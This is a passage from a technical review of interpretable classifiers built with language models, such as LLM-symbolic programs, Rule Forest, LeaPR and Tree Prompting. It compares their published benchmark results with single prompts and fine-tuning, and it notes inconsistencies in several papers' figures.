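Error count scores much higher than the other two methods on DT-Hard, but the table mixes old and new results. The ICLR version replaced the preprint's 89.75% for error count with 96.83% and left the other two rows unchanged. The lead over accuracy-based choice therefore grew from 9 points to 16 without a new run of that method. Accuracy-based choice also varied widely on this task, with a spread of 18 points between runs. On the bird tasks, error count is never more than 4 points better than random choice.

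The wording of the RuleSum request matters less. With three paraphrases written by other models, scores on DT-Hard ranged from 97.5% to 99.3%, all slightly above the 96.8% for the original wording. On the bird tasks, no paraphrase changed accuracy by more than about 4 points. These tests varied only the request to the writing model, so they do not show how rewording the finished rules would affect the answering model.

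### DT-Hard and the limits of greedy splitting

An input in DT-Hard is a line such as "x1=A1; x2=B1; x3=C1", and the label is one of four arbitrary words. The published rules amount to this table.

| x1 | x2 | Label if x3 = C1 | Label if x3 = C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | B1 | foo | bar |
| A1 | B2 | sin | han |
| A2 | B1 | sin | han |
| A2 | B2 | foo | bar |

The label is foo or sin when x3 is C1, and bar or han when x3 is C2. The choice between the two depends on whether x1 and x2 have matching numbers.

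If all eight inputs are equally common, each of the four labels has a share of one quarter and the Gini impurity is 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75. Splitting on x3 leaves two equally common labels in each group and lowers the impurity to 0.50. Splitting on either x1 or x2 leaves all four labels equally common in both groups, so the impurity stays at 0.75.

CART would therefore split on x3 first. Each resulting group is then an instance of the two-property problem from the background section, where neither remaining test lowers the impurity on its own. A tree that stops there labels half the examples correctly, although two more levels would make it perfect. In practice, CART might make the next split correctly by luck, because a real sample is slightly uneven and there are only three variables to try. With many irrelevant variables, it would have little basis for choosing the right one.

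A prompt can avoid the problem because one rule can mention several variables at once. Suppose the root of an LSP has correct rules for seven of the eight inputs but lacks one for A1, B2, C1. The final rule, "otherwise, the label is foo", then mislabels that input, whose correct label is sin. If 64 examples are spread evenly over the eight inputs, the foo branch holds 24, of which 8 are wrong. The other branches have no errors, so the training code expands the foo branch.

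The writing model now receives examples of only three inputs, two labelled foo and one labelled sin. It has to write only one new rule, that A1 with B2 means sin. The root can stay as it is. A method that keeps all its rules in one prompt would have to add this rule without disturbing the others.

Wang and colleagues show a real program of this kind with a test accuracy of 96%. Its root has rules for sin, bar and han and labels everything else foo. The input A1, B2, C1 matches none of the specific rules, so the root predicts foo. The prompt on the foo branch has a rule that A1 with C1 means sin, and the next prompt has a rule that B2 with C1 means sin, which is correct. The rule on the foo branch is not always right, because A1 with C1 is foo when x2 is B1, so the prompt below it is needed to separate the two cases.

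The paper's commentary on this example misreports the root's mistaken prediction as "sin". The trace beside it shows that the root predicted "foo" and that "sin" is the correct label. Wang and colleagues note that the rules at different nodes repeat each other. The search rewards accuracy and does not penalize length, so nothing removes the repetition.

DT-Hard is a weak test of generalisation because its three variables, with two values each, allow only eight inputs. A random batch of 64 would include all eight more than 99% of the time. Every test input has therefore almost certainly appeared in training with its label, and a lookup table with eight rows would score 100%. The task measures whether the writing model can state eight facts and the answering model can apply them, both without error.

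The remaining errors are probably partly due to randomness in the model's answers. Each input makes up about an eighth of the test set, so a program that always gave the same answer to the same input would lose about 12.5 points for each input it got wrong. A score of 96% suggests that the model answers at least one input correctly sometimes and incorrectly at other times.

For comparison, *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a test in which memorising would not help. A language model proposes short programs for a yes/no task with 200 labelled examples, and separate software checks them. The finished program is then tested on 10,000 new examples. In one illustration, GPT-5 received 100 labelled numbers of 100 digits each and arrived at a standard test for prime numbers.

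### IL-Bench

DT-Hard is one of 16 tasks in IL-Bench, the Interpretable-Learning Benchmark, which Wang and colleagues built for the same paper. They wanted tasks that a model could not solve from general knowledge. Classifying the sentiment of film reviews would be unsuitable, because a model can do it without labelled examples.

Three of the tasks are symbolic. A program builds a random decision tree, draws a value for each variable and uses the tree to assign the label. DT-Easy and DT-Medium each have two labels, and their published examples have two variables. DT-Hard has three variables and four labels. The program can generate harder versions without limit.

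Six tasks use photographs of birds such as waxwings, albatrosses and swallows from CUB, a well-known collection of similar-looking species. GPT-4 turned each photograph into a written description, and labels such as "class_1" replaced the species names. None of the models Wang and colleagues tried did better than random guessing on these descriptions without learning rules from labelled examples.

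An ordinary caption might leave out the small detail that separates two species, so GPT-4 also saw photographs of the other species in the task and described the target in contrast to them. Choosing those photographs requires knowing the target's species. The test descriptions were probably produced the same way. If so, the scores are hard to apply elsewhere, because nobody could produce equivalent descriptions for a new, unidentified bird. This problem affects every method in the comparison, so it may not change their ranking.

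The other seven tasks use screenshots from Palworld, a video game with about 150 creatures. Each task groups three to five creatures that look alike, such as blue dragons, and again hides their names. Wang and colleagues chose the game because it was released after their models' training data ended. Every existing image collection they tried was already familiar to at least one model.

### Text results

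The comparison on text includes four prompt-optimization methods that each produce a single prompt. APE samples many instructions and keeps the best. OPRO uses evolutionary search to develop new instructions from earlier ones. APO revises an instruction based on its errors and keeps several versions in a beam. PromptAgent also uses errors, but it explores possible revisions as a tree, then discards the tree once it has found the best prompt.

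The ICLR version adds a baseline that was not in the preprint, Tree Prompting adapted to use GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-2. The paper describes Tree Prompting as a method from before the era of large language models, although the original Tree Prompting experiments included Llama-2. Tree Prompting's accuracy depends on its pool of prompts, but the paper gives no details of the pool used for this baseline.

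GPT-3.5 answered the prompts for every method. The bird column in this table is the average of the six published scores, and the last column is the published average over all nine tasks.

| Method | DT-Easy | DT-Medium | DT-Hard | Birds | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 50.0 | 50.2 | 30.3 | 60.8 | 55.48 |
| Tree Prompting, adapted | 100.0 | 83.5 | 57.8 | 58.2 | 65.64 |
| APE | 100.0 | 85.0 | 75.7 | 57.7 | 67.42 |
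| APO | 100.0 | 96.7 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 70.67 |
| PromptAgent | 97.7 | 88.5 | 64.3 | 66.3 | 72.40 |
| LSP | 99.8 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 68.5 | 78.53 |

LSP has the highest average, 6 points above PromptAgent and 13 above Tree Prompting. More than half of its lead over PromptAgent comes from DT-Hard. Across the six bird tasks, it leads PromptAgent by only 2 points. OPRO is close to chance on all three symbolic tasks, so it seems to have found no usable rules there.

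The bird results vary considerably from task to task.

| Task | Labels | Tree Prompting | PromptAgent | LSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waxwing | 2 | 55.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| Waterthrush | 2 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Jaeger | 2 | 73.9 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Albatross | 3 | 47.8 | 74.4 | 61.1 |
| Blackbird | 4 | 65.6 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| Swallow | 4 | 53.9 | 57.2 | 62.9 |

PromptAgent beats LSP on Albatross by 74.44% to 61.11%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The other methods all score below 55% there, so PromptAgent may have found a distinguishing feature that the rest missed. APE is also slightly ahead of LSP on Blackbird, with 80.0%. LSP has the best score on the other four bird tasks, usually by about 5 points. The figures are consistent with test sets of about 30 descriptions per species, in which case a 5-point lead on a task with two species is a difference of three descriptions.

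When GPT-4 both wrote and answered the prompts, LSP scored 99.5% on DT-Hard. On the bird datasets, it scored only 63.3% for Waxwing and 62.8% for Waterthrush, about the same as with GPT-3.5. The bird descriptions may not contain enough information to separate the species reliably.

Wang and colleagues attribute LSP's lead to its branches, because each prompt has to cover only part of the data and the answering model makes fewer mistakes with short instructions than with long lists of conditions. Both explanations are plausible, and the DT-Hard program illustrates the first. But LSP differs from the prompt-optimization methods in its kind of prompt as well as its branches. Those methods mostly search for a good description of the task, whereas RuleSum asks the writing model for concrete rules. The paper gives no test accuracy for RuleSum with a single prompt, so it is unclear how much of the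 gain would remain without branches.

The paper also compares LSP with APO over successive training rounds on DT-Hard and three bird tasks, and finds that LSP fits the training examples faster. This would be expected even if the branches didn't help on new data, because LSP can add a prompt in each round while APO can only rewrite its single prompt.

### Image results and changes since the preprint

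On the Palworld images, the choice of answering model affects the comparison more than the choice of method does. The preprint used Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, and the ICLR version used the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash. These are the published averages over the seven tasks.

| Method | Preprint, 2024 | ICLR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 49.26 | 28.09 |
| APE | 64.38 | 47.45 |
| PromptAgent | 54.74 | 66.33 |
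| Tree Prompting, adapted | not tested | 67.20 |
| APO | 58.45 | 76.38 |
| LSP | 84.47 | 96.83 |

LSP gained 12 points, APO gained 18, APE lost 17, and OPRO lost 21, so APO replaced APE as the best prompt-optimization method. On one task with three creatures, OPRO fell from 86.7% to 13.3%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A newer model should not be that much worse at recognising creatures, so the cause was probably something else, such as a prompt that led the model to give answers outside the list of labels.

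Individual runs also differed widely. PromptAgent averaged 53% on the same task with a spread of 40 points, which would fit one run at 13% and another at 93%. The test sets appear to have five images per creature, or about 130 images. LSP misclassified four or five of them, and its lead is too large to be due to chance. The size of the lead it would have over a carefully tuned single prompt is less certain.

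On the text tasks, LSP's score on DT-Hard rose from 89.75% in the preprint to 96.83% in the ICLR version, while APE's fell from 87.00% to 75.67%. LSP's lead over the best single prompt on DT-Hard therefore grew from less than 3 points to 19. LSP's bird scores are identical in both versions, as are all the text scores of OPRO, APO and PromptAgent. Wang and colleagues evidently reran some experiments and kept older figures for the rest. They used GPT-3.5 for the text tasks in both versions and do not explain the improvement.

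The ICLR paper's main text still gives the preprint's margins for LSP over the next best method, 20.09 points for images and 4.89 for text, while the new tables give 20.45 and 6.13. Some averages also contain small errors. PromptAgent's nine text scores average 72.06%, not the printed 72.40%, and Tree Prompting's image scores average 67.02%, not 67.20%. The preprint lists LSP's image average as 84.47% in one table and 84.76% in another, and only the second matches the individual scores. These discrepancies don't change the order of the methods.

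### ProtoTree and other image classifiers

Two further baselines apply only to images. ProtoTree, a neural network arranged as a binary tree, averaged 84.33%. Each of its nodes stores a small patch from a training image and tests whether something similar appears in the new image. An ordinary decision tree on raw pixels averaged 68.20%.

In the ICLR version, LSP beats ProtoTree by 12.5 points on average and loses only on the first set of fire creatures, by 93.3% to 100%. In the preprint, LSP scored 84.76% with Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, about the same as ProtoTree. It did better only when the larger GPT-4V wrote the rules, which raised its average to 95.67%. With Gemini 1.5 Flash both writing and applying the rules, LSP reaches 96.83%, so having GPT-4V write them is no longer an advantage. The ICLR paper still repeats the claim that GPT-4 consistently learns better programs.

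The comparison with ProtoTree may also mix different test sets. On one task with four electric creatures, the new scores for LSP and the prompt-optimization methods are consistent with a test set of 20 images. ProtoTree's score of 82.67% is possible with three runs on 25 images, but not on 20. Two other tasks have a similar mismatch. The ProtoTree figures are the same in both versions of the paper, so Wang and colleagues probably changed these tasks without running ProtoTree again.

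They also tested how well each method handles images unlike those in training. GPT-4 redrew the creatures with instructions to keep their key features. An LSP with rules from GPT-4V retained between 90% and 100% of its original accuracy, while ProtoTree retained less. Written rules about a creature's shape or colour should transfer better than stored patches, which can capture the background of a screenshot. But the test may favour LSP, because GPT-4 models both redrew the images and wrote the rules, and such a model is most likely to preserve the features it can name.

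### Evidence from newer models

The models in these experiments are long out of date. A literature search found no IL-Bench results for newer models, so there is no direct evidence of whether LSP still beats a single optimized prompt. Both explanations Wang and colleagues give for its advantage depend on weaknesses of older models, which struggled to find conditional rules in a batch of examples and to follow long instructions.

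Results on related tasks suggest that finding the rules has become much easier. *ALBI* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes logical rules, software tests them against examples, and the model revises any that fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved all 30 tasks in a standard set, typically in one or two attempts. However, the examples contain no errors, and a conventional search program solved all 30 tasks faster without a language model. GPT-4 almost solved DT-Hard with an LSP in 2024, so a current model would probably solve it with a single prompt.

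The Palworld tasks have also lost part of their purpose. Current models have very probably seen the game in training, so they may already know which features distinguish its creatures, although they would still have to learn which hidden name belongs to which creature. New symbolic tasks are easier to make because a program generates them. With 20 two-valued variables, there would be about a million possible inputs, too many for a method to succeed by memorising each one.

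## Designs that use logic, voting or code in place of prompt-only trees

In Tree Prompting, ACT and LLM-symbolic programs, branches combine the answers, and a language model has to answer at least one prompt for every prediction. Other designs replace the branches with a logical formula or a simple count, use the language model only during training, or do both. When the model is used only during training, it writes code, phrase lists or numerical cut-offs that an ordinary program then applies. The way the answers are combined affects how easily a reader can get from them to the prediction. The reader can reproduce the answers themselves only if the model isn't needed after training.

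### Logical rules over descriptions of images

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, CVPR 2026) presents a method for finding a rule that separates two small sets of images. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes the images, and a conventional search finds the rule. Training has three steps.

1. The model looks at the examples and lists objects, properties and actions that might matter, such as "birthday cake", "lit" and "blow".
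2. It goes through the images again and records which items on the list appear in each one.
3. The search builds logical formulas from these records and keeps the one that classifies the most examples correctly.

The formulas can test whether an object is present, whether it has a property and how many of it there are. They can join these tests with "and", "or", "exclusive or" and "not", and they can compare numbers. LLM-symbolic programs have none of these operators. One of the published programs is

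(and (exists_object (get_objects IMG) birthday cake) (exists_object (get_objects IMG) candles))

where IMG is the image and get_objects returns the model's record of what is in it.

There are too many possible formulas to try in an arbitrary order, so each item e gets a weight:

w(e) = (n₊ / N₊) · n₊ / (n₊ + n₋)

Here N₊ is the number of positive images, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative images that contain the item. Suppose there are six images of each kind. A cake that appears in all six positives and one negative has a weight of 6/7, or 0.86. Candles that appear in all six positives and three negatives have a weight of 0.67, and a person who appears in one image of each kind has a weight of 0.08. The search tries formulas with higher-weight items first. "Cake" alone classifies 11 of the 12 images correctly and "candles" alone 9, while "cake and candles" classifies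 all 12 correctly if no negative image has both. The search ranks formulas by accuracy on the examples and breaks ties by weight. It takes up to 10 seconds per task and makes no model calls, because the records already exist.

A reader can use the records to check exactly whether the formula is true of an image, but the model can get the records wrong. If it leaves the candles off its list, the formula returns "no" for a picture of a cake with candles. Wüst and colleagues found that models did omit relevant properties, and that one of them, Kimi-VL, produced malformed records for about 13% of the cases in one dataset.

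They compared the programs with direct prompts to the same five open models. The three Bongard datasets use photographs and give six positive and six negative examples per task. COCOLogic has ten logical rules about photographs, and CLEVR-Hans3 has three rules about computer-generated scenes. Both give 20 examples per task. The table shows the published balanced accuracies averaged over the five models, where chance is 50%.

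| Dataset | Direct prompt | Vision-Language Program |
|---|---|---|
| Bongard-HOI | 64.3 | 72.9 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| Bongard-RWR | 50.1 | 53.3 |
| COCOLogic | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 48.5 | 75.2 |

The average gain is 8.4 points, but it falls to 3.9 without CLEVR-Hans3. The direct prompt did better in 5 of the 25 pairings of model and dataset. Wüst and colleagues attribute the weak result on Bongard-OpenWorld to wrong labels. A formula that fits every mislabelled example is likely to fail on new images, while a loosely worded rule may still work.

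Models that reason at length before answering are a stronger baseline. On COCOLogic, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 78.5%, while the non-reasoning version of GPT-5 with a program scored 81.8% using about a seventh as many tokens. With Qwen3, the reasoning model scored higher, 81.8% to 78.8%. These are single runs on ten tasks, so the reduction in token use is better established than either difference in accuracy.

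The explicit formulas also made one fault easy to repair. Some of Qwen3's programs for CLEVR-Hans3 tested for red or gold, colours that merely happened to correlate with the correct label in the examples. Deleting both colours from the list of properties raised accuracy by 13.3 points.

### Counting yes answers

*Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tree with a count. The method comes from Vela Research, the group behind GPTree, and was first called Random Rule Forest. Like GPTree, it predicts which startup founders will succeed, here in data where 158 of 8,204 (1.9%) do.

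A language model reads 20 founders at a time, half of them successful, and writes ten yes/no questions. After 25 rounds there were 240 usable questions, but many repeated each other, and a filter for similar meaning left 62. The remaining steps use the model's answers:

- A first screen on separate founders drops questions with very low precision. It removed 12.
- If two questions get different answers for fewer than 15% of founders, only the more precise one stays.
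- The program ranks the rest by F0.5 and keeps the top N. It predicts success when at least T of the answers are yes.

Cross-validation chooses N and T, and the typical result was eight questions with a threshold of six. In one published example, the founder has degrees in philosophy and neuroscience, has started several companies and has held a senior post at a public technology company. The model answered yes to seven of the eight questions and no only to whether the founder's background is mainly technical. Seven yes answers met the threshold, so the program flagged the founder, who later succeeded.

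Anyone can check that count, which is much easier than adding up the leaf values of 100 boosted trees. A wrong answer also does less damage than in a tree. If one of the seven yes answers should have been no, the total would still be six. The answers themselves are harder to check. One question asks whether the founder has a strong personal brand, and the card gives no criterion for that. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody verified the answers and that the interpretability comes from how the method combines them.

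| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule Forest | 10.3 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Rule Forest with eight expert questions | 16.4 | 6.4 | 12.5 |
| Logistic regression on the model's questions | 11.2 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| o3, prompt with four examples | 7.7 | 19.6 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt without examples | 7.9 | 13.9 | 8.7 |
| GPTree | 6.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |

Giving each question an equal vote scored about the same here as logistic regression, which learns a weight for each question. When Griffin and colleagues cut the data to 15 successes at the same success rate, the equal-vote count scored 8.8 and the learned weights about 4.3. At a success rate of 5%, the learned weights caught up once there were about 100 successes. Unlike a tree, a count cannot make one question depend on the answer to another.

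The advantage over a direct prompt is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between Rule Forest and o3 runs from −3.4 to +5.5 points. The score also depends on which model writes the questions. Questions from GPT-4o-mini gave 9.7, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave 7.9 and 4.8, both below the direct prompts. Griffin and colleagues link GPT-5.2's low score to its producing far fewer distinct questions. Raising the similarity threshold from 15% to 20% also lowered the score, to 5.9.

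An investor wrote the eight expert questions, such as whether the founder had sold an earlier startup for over $50 million. These questions cut the shortlist from about 120 founders with 13 successes to about 60 with 10. The shorter list is useful to someone who has to meet every founder on it, although the interval for the gain in precision just includes zero. GPTree did worse than a plain prompt on this data, whereas Xiong and colleagues found the reverse on a dataset where successes were five times as common.

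Answering all the questions for the evaluation set cost about $21 and would take 67 hours if the calls ran one at a time, compared with one or two hours for a direct prompt. A finished card needs about eight calls per founder, and sometimes fewer, because a program with eight questions and a threshold of six can stop after the third no.

### Tests written as code

*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) objects to designs like GPTree because a model must apply each rule to each case, so the cost of running the model grows with the data and results vary between runs. Code avoids both problems. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, a language model writes the tests as Python functions that turn an input into a number. The resulting classifiers, called LeaPR models, run without a neural network.

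One of the two training algorithms, D-ID3, adapts ID3, a tree-learning method from 1986 that resembles CART. It repeats four steps.

1. It picks the leaf responsible for the most training error.
2. It sends the language model the tests on the path to that leaf and, where the data can be written as text, some of the labelled examples there.
3. The model writes new functions meant to separate those examples.
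4. The algorithm tries each new function, and those proposed higher on the same path, with every cut-off, and makes the best split.

The other algorithm, F2, prompts the language model for functions that help the classifier as a whole. It fits a large set of trees, measures how much each function contributes, and gives the language model those scores before the next request.

On images of handwritten digits, D-ID3 reached a leaf that held mostly 8s and 5s. GPT-5 mini wrote a 30-line function that counts the ends of strokes, meaning inked pixels with only one inked neighbour. A well-formed 8 has none because it consists of closed loops, while a 5 has two. The function always gives the same count for the same image, and a reader can see why an 8 with a gap in its outline might be mistaken for a 5. The language model influences the prediction only through its choice of what to measure, but a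 reader still has to check that the code matches its description.

In the chess experiment, each predictor estimates White's chance of winning from a board position, with estimates from the chess engine Stockfish as the correct answers. The last column shows how often each predictor picks the same move as Stockfish. Both LeaPR rows use D-ID3, and the transformer is a neural network with 270 million parameters.

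| Predictor | Training positions | Error in win probability | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on the raw board | 200,000 | 0.248 | 14.5% |
| LeaPR, GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 0.156 | 17.2% |
| LeaPR, GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 0.160 | 33.5% |
| Transformer | 50 million | 0.161 | 30.3% |
| Transformer | 500 million | not given | 58.5% |

LeaPR, which uses code and trees, matches a transformer trained on 250 times as many positions. But the transformer keeps improving with more data, while LeaPR barely improved beyond 200,000 positions. Low error doesn't guarantee good moves, since the version with the smallest error chose Stockfish's move about half as often as the version with GPT-5 mini.

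The written functions add little on images. The best LeaPR model classified 96.9% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.8% for a neural network and 95.6% for trees trained on raw pixels. For pictures of clothing, the figures were 88.5%, 90.9% and 88.3%. Only two of the eight LeaPR results on these datasets were better than those of the trees trained on raw pixels. The language model was given the names of the classes but no images, which may explain much of the poor performance.

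The text task was to tell human writing from a language model's. LeaPR reached an F1 score of 98.8, just behind a specialised neural detector at 99.0. Two of its three most important features were the share of quotation marks that are curly and the share of the text inside parentheses. Human texts used either curly or straight quotation marks throughout, while the machine-written ones often mixed them. These are accidents of how people collected and formatted the texts, so the high score may not carry over to other writing. The problem was visible because LeaPR's features are readable, but a neural detector could rely on the same accidents without anyone noticing.

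A full LeaPR model is much harder to read than any single function in it. After training, the researchers fit 500 trees, each up to 50 tests deep, to as many as 1,000 functions, and one chess model has about 50,000 lines of code. They found the important features with SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction after it is made. The reported accuracies are for these large forests, and the paper does not compare a single small tree with neural networks.

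CLIPPER, a method by Kumar and colleagues, builds a small classifier one rule at a time. In each round, a coding model writes a rule, and the program scores it on all the training data and then reweights the examples, much as AdaBoost does. If the positive examples a rule matches have a total weight of p and the negative examples it matches have a total weight of q, the rule's own weight is roughly ½ · log(p/q). A rule with p = 0.20 and q = 0.05 gets a weight of 0.69. If the classifier starts from −0.50 and this is the only rule that matches a text, the total is +0.19 and the prediction is positive. Classifiers typically had 5 to 14 rules, so a person can add up the weights by hand.

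The coding model helped most on text. On five spam and review datasets with 750 training examples, its rules, which test for words, misclassified 16.4% of texts, while a conventional search over the same kind of rule misclassified 26.0%. On tables with 1,200 examples, the conventional search was slightly better when it could use every row, with an error of 22.0% against 22.4%. In a test with 250 examples, replacing the names of columns and categories with meaningless codes raised CLIPPER's error from 22.7% to 23.8%, so part of its success on tables comes from what the model already knows about the subject. Kumar and colleagues do not report a direct prompt's error on the text tasks. Small models scored about 94% on film reviews in the ACT experiments, so word rules are probably a good deal less accurate there.

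### Longer phrase lists at each node

Aug-Tree came before Tree Prompting and makes a smaller change to CART. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) starts with trees that test whether a text contains a given word or phrase, and uses a language model only to add phrases to the list at each node. The work appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2023 as *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*.

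CART first finds the best single phrase for a split, for example "dull". The program then prompts GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases, adds them one at a time, and discards any that make the split worse. The finished node checks whether the text contains any phrase on the list, so a review that uses "dreary" or "lifeless" takes the same branch as one that uses "dull".

A reader can check such a node with a text search and delete a phrase that doesn't belong. The list shows that the model judged "dreary" to resemble "dull". Three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the original, and the averages ranged from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random pairings. The list doesn't account for context, so "never dull" also matches "dull". On average, only 0.8 of about 83 distinct candidates per split survived the screening, so many nodes must be the same as in plain CART.

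On four datasets, the longer lists gave Aug-Tree a ROC AUC between 0.02 and 0.11 higher than CART's. Its accuracy was still only 61.3% on the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and 57.1% on SST2, while BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 87.5% and 92.4% after fine-tuning. A prediction takes only a few text searches, though, and Singh and colleagues report that their models are often more than 1,000 times faster or smaller than a language model.

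Most of the loss comes from using a tree. The same paper describes a second design that adds up a fixed score for every phrase in the text, with the scores derived from a fine-tuned BERT. This design also needs no model for the phrases it has stored, yet it reached 81.6% and 86.9% on those two datasets. A path through a tree checks only a few words, but the opinion in a review is usually spread over many.

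### Trees built from column names alone

*Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models* (Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk, 2025) also removes the training data. GPT-4o mini receives the name and description of each column in a table, proposes a cut-off and estimates the probability of each label on either side. For example, it might propose a glucose level of 140 and estimate an 85% chance of diabetes above it. The program calculates Gini impurity from these estimates, chooses the best column and repeats the process on each branch. It stops when one label reaches a probability of 0.9 or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

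CART weights the impurity of each branch by its size, which is unknown without data. Carrasco and colleagues use the harmonic mean instead:

H = 2 · G₁ · G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)

The harmonic mean of the two branches' impurities favours lopsided splits, although they argue that it favours splits that work well on both sides. A split with impurities of 0.10 and 0.50 has a harmonic mean of 0.17, so the method prefers it to a split with 0.25 on both sides, which has a harmonic mean of 0.25 but a lower plain average. If the model rates one branch as pure, the score is zero, however mixed the other branch is and however few cases the pure one would contain.

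The finished tree is completely explicit, so a reader can follow a patient with a glucose level of 150 to a leaf without using a model. But the language model supplies every cut-off and leaf label, and no measurement supports them. The table gives accuracy for trees of depth 5, except that the trees fitted to four examples could grow to depth 7. The second column gives the accuracy of a language model that classifies each row of data directly.

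| Dataset | Tree without data | Model asked about each row | CART, 4 examples | CART, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 75 | 51 | 66 | 79 |
| Credit | 50 | 45 | 56 | 74 |
| Weather | 50 | 88 | 53 | 91 |
| Liver damage | 83 | 88 | 88 | 92 |
| Approval of Chile's president | 42 | 66 | 69 | 73 |

The diabetes tree is nearly as good as one fitted to the full data, but that dataset is public and widely used, so GPT-4o mini may have been trained on it. Carrasco and colleagues included the survey on Chile's president because it is newer than the model's training data, and on that survey the tree does worse than random guessing. On weather, the tree performs at chance, although asking the model directly about each row reaches 88%. The model seems to have the relevant knowledge, but the method loses it when turning it into cut-offs and probabilities. Accuracy understates the tree's performance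 on liver damage, because a classifier can apparently score 88% there by calling everyone healthy. On macro F1, the tree leads by 63 to 47.

The paper's text also claims that deeper trees are generally more accurate, citing a rise from 49% to 74% on diabetes. But its table shows 74% or 75% on diabetes at every depth, and the 49% is from the weather data. Accuracy clearly improved only on the credit data, from 33% at depth 3 to 56% at depth 7.

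## Accuracy and cost beside fine-tuning and single prompts

Every design so far needs labelled examples, except trees built from label definitions or column names, and anyone who has labelled examples could use them to fine-tune a model instead. The Tree Prompting paper claims in its abstract that the method is "competitive with fine-tuning". Morris and colleagues base this on a comparison using GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), where they report that Tree Prompting is less stable than fine-tuning but does better on 5 of 10 tasks.

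### The 2023 comparison with fine-tuning

The boosted trees do better than the fine-tuned model on five of the ten tasks, using about 36 language-model calls per text. A single tree uses about eight calls but does better on only three tasks. The fine-tuned model classifies each text in one pass.

Morris and colleagues copied all their fine-tuning scores from Xu and colleagues, who had fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on 128 labelled examples per class as a baseline for kNN Prompting. For SST2 that is 256 texts, whereas Morris and colleagues list 67,350 training texts for the trees and don't mention using fewer.

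| Dataset | Texts for fine-tuning | Texts for trees | Fine-tuned | One tree | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 256 | 67,350 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| SUBJ | 256 | 8,000 | 86.1 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| MPQA | 256 | 8,600 | 87.6 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| AGNews | 512 | 120,000 | 88.3 | 80.9 | 83.2 |
| CB | 250 at most | 250 | 70.0 | 58.9 | 63.7 |
| CR | 256 | 1,770 | 86.7 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| DBPedia | 1,792 | 50,000 | 96.5 | 91.0 | 94.7 |
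| MR | 256 | 8,660 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| RTE | 256 | 2,490 | 55.4 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| TREC | 768 | 5,450 | 71.2 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| *Average* | | | 81.9 | 79.3 | 81.2 |

The fine-tuned model has the highest average, although it had far less data than the trees on nine of the ten datasets. On AGNews, where the task is to sort news stories into four topics, the trees had over 200 times as many labelled texts and still scored 5 to 7 points lower. On CB, the only dataset where the amounts were similar, the fine-tuned model scored 6 points higher than the boosted trees, which is probably a difference of only three or four texts.

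Xu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and published the standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs varied. Four of the boosted trees' five wins, on SST2, SUBJ, MR and RTE, are by less than one standard deviation of the fine-tuning runs. Only the 8-point lead on TREC is clearly larger. Four of the five losses exceed one standard deviation. The exception is CR, where the fine-tuning runs had a standard deviation of 13.2 points. That would fit nine runs at about 91% and one failed run near 50%. If so, a typical fine-tuned model beats the boosted trees on CR by about 7 points instead of 3.

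The published table contains an eleventh comparison, which is almost certainly a mistake. It lists 81.9% for fine-tuned GPT-2 Large and 47.4% for the boosted trees on the Emotion dataset of tweets, but Xu and colleagues did not use that dataset. The GPT-2 Large figure matches their average for that model over their ten datasets, 81.88%, and another figure in the Emotion column matches their average for fine-tuned BERT, 82.31%. Someone seems to have copied the averages into the Emotion column. The text's count of 10 tasks is therefore right, and the 34-point gap on Emotion is not a valid comparison.

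More data would probably have helped fine-tuning too. With 128 examples per class, BERT scored 88.3% on SST2 and 83.0% on MR. The fine-tuned BERT in Singh and colleagues' phrase-list experiments, presumably trained on the full datasets, scored 92.4% and 87.5%. The test sets may not be identical, but a gain of about 4 points is plausible. If GPT-2 Large gained half as much, it would beat the boosted trees on both datasets.

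Xu and colleagues compared kNN Prompting with fine-tuning on the same model and the same amount of data. With GPT-2 Large and 128 examples per class, kNN Prompting averaged 79.7% on the ten datasets, about 2 points below fine-tuning. It also scored slightly higher than the single tree, using one call per text and usually much less data. Xu and colleagues expected fine-tuning a large model to still beat kNN Prompting for anyone with enough computing power.

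### Using a larger model than one could fine-tune

The 2023 claim is more convincing as advice to someone who can prompt a large model but fine-tune only a small one. A single tree using Llama-2 7B, which has nine times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large, averages 87.0% on the same ten datasets and beats the fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on nine of them. A single tree using GPT-J averages 84.9% and beats the fine-tuned model on eight. The trees still had more data, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from the larger model.

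kNN Prompting separates the two effects better, because Xu and colleagues kept the data at 128 examples per class while they increased the model's size. It overtook both fine-tuned baselines with a model of 6 billion parameters, at 82.7%, and reached 85.4% with one of 30 billion. A larger model can therefore make up for the lack of fine-tuning, but this method has no branches and needs only one prompt.

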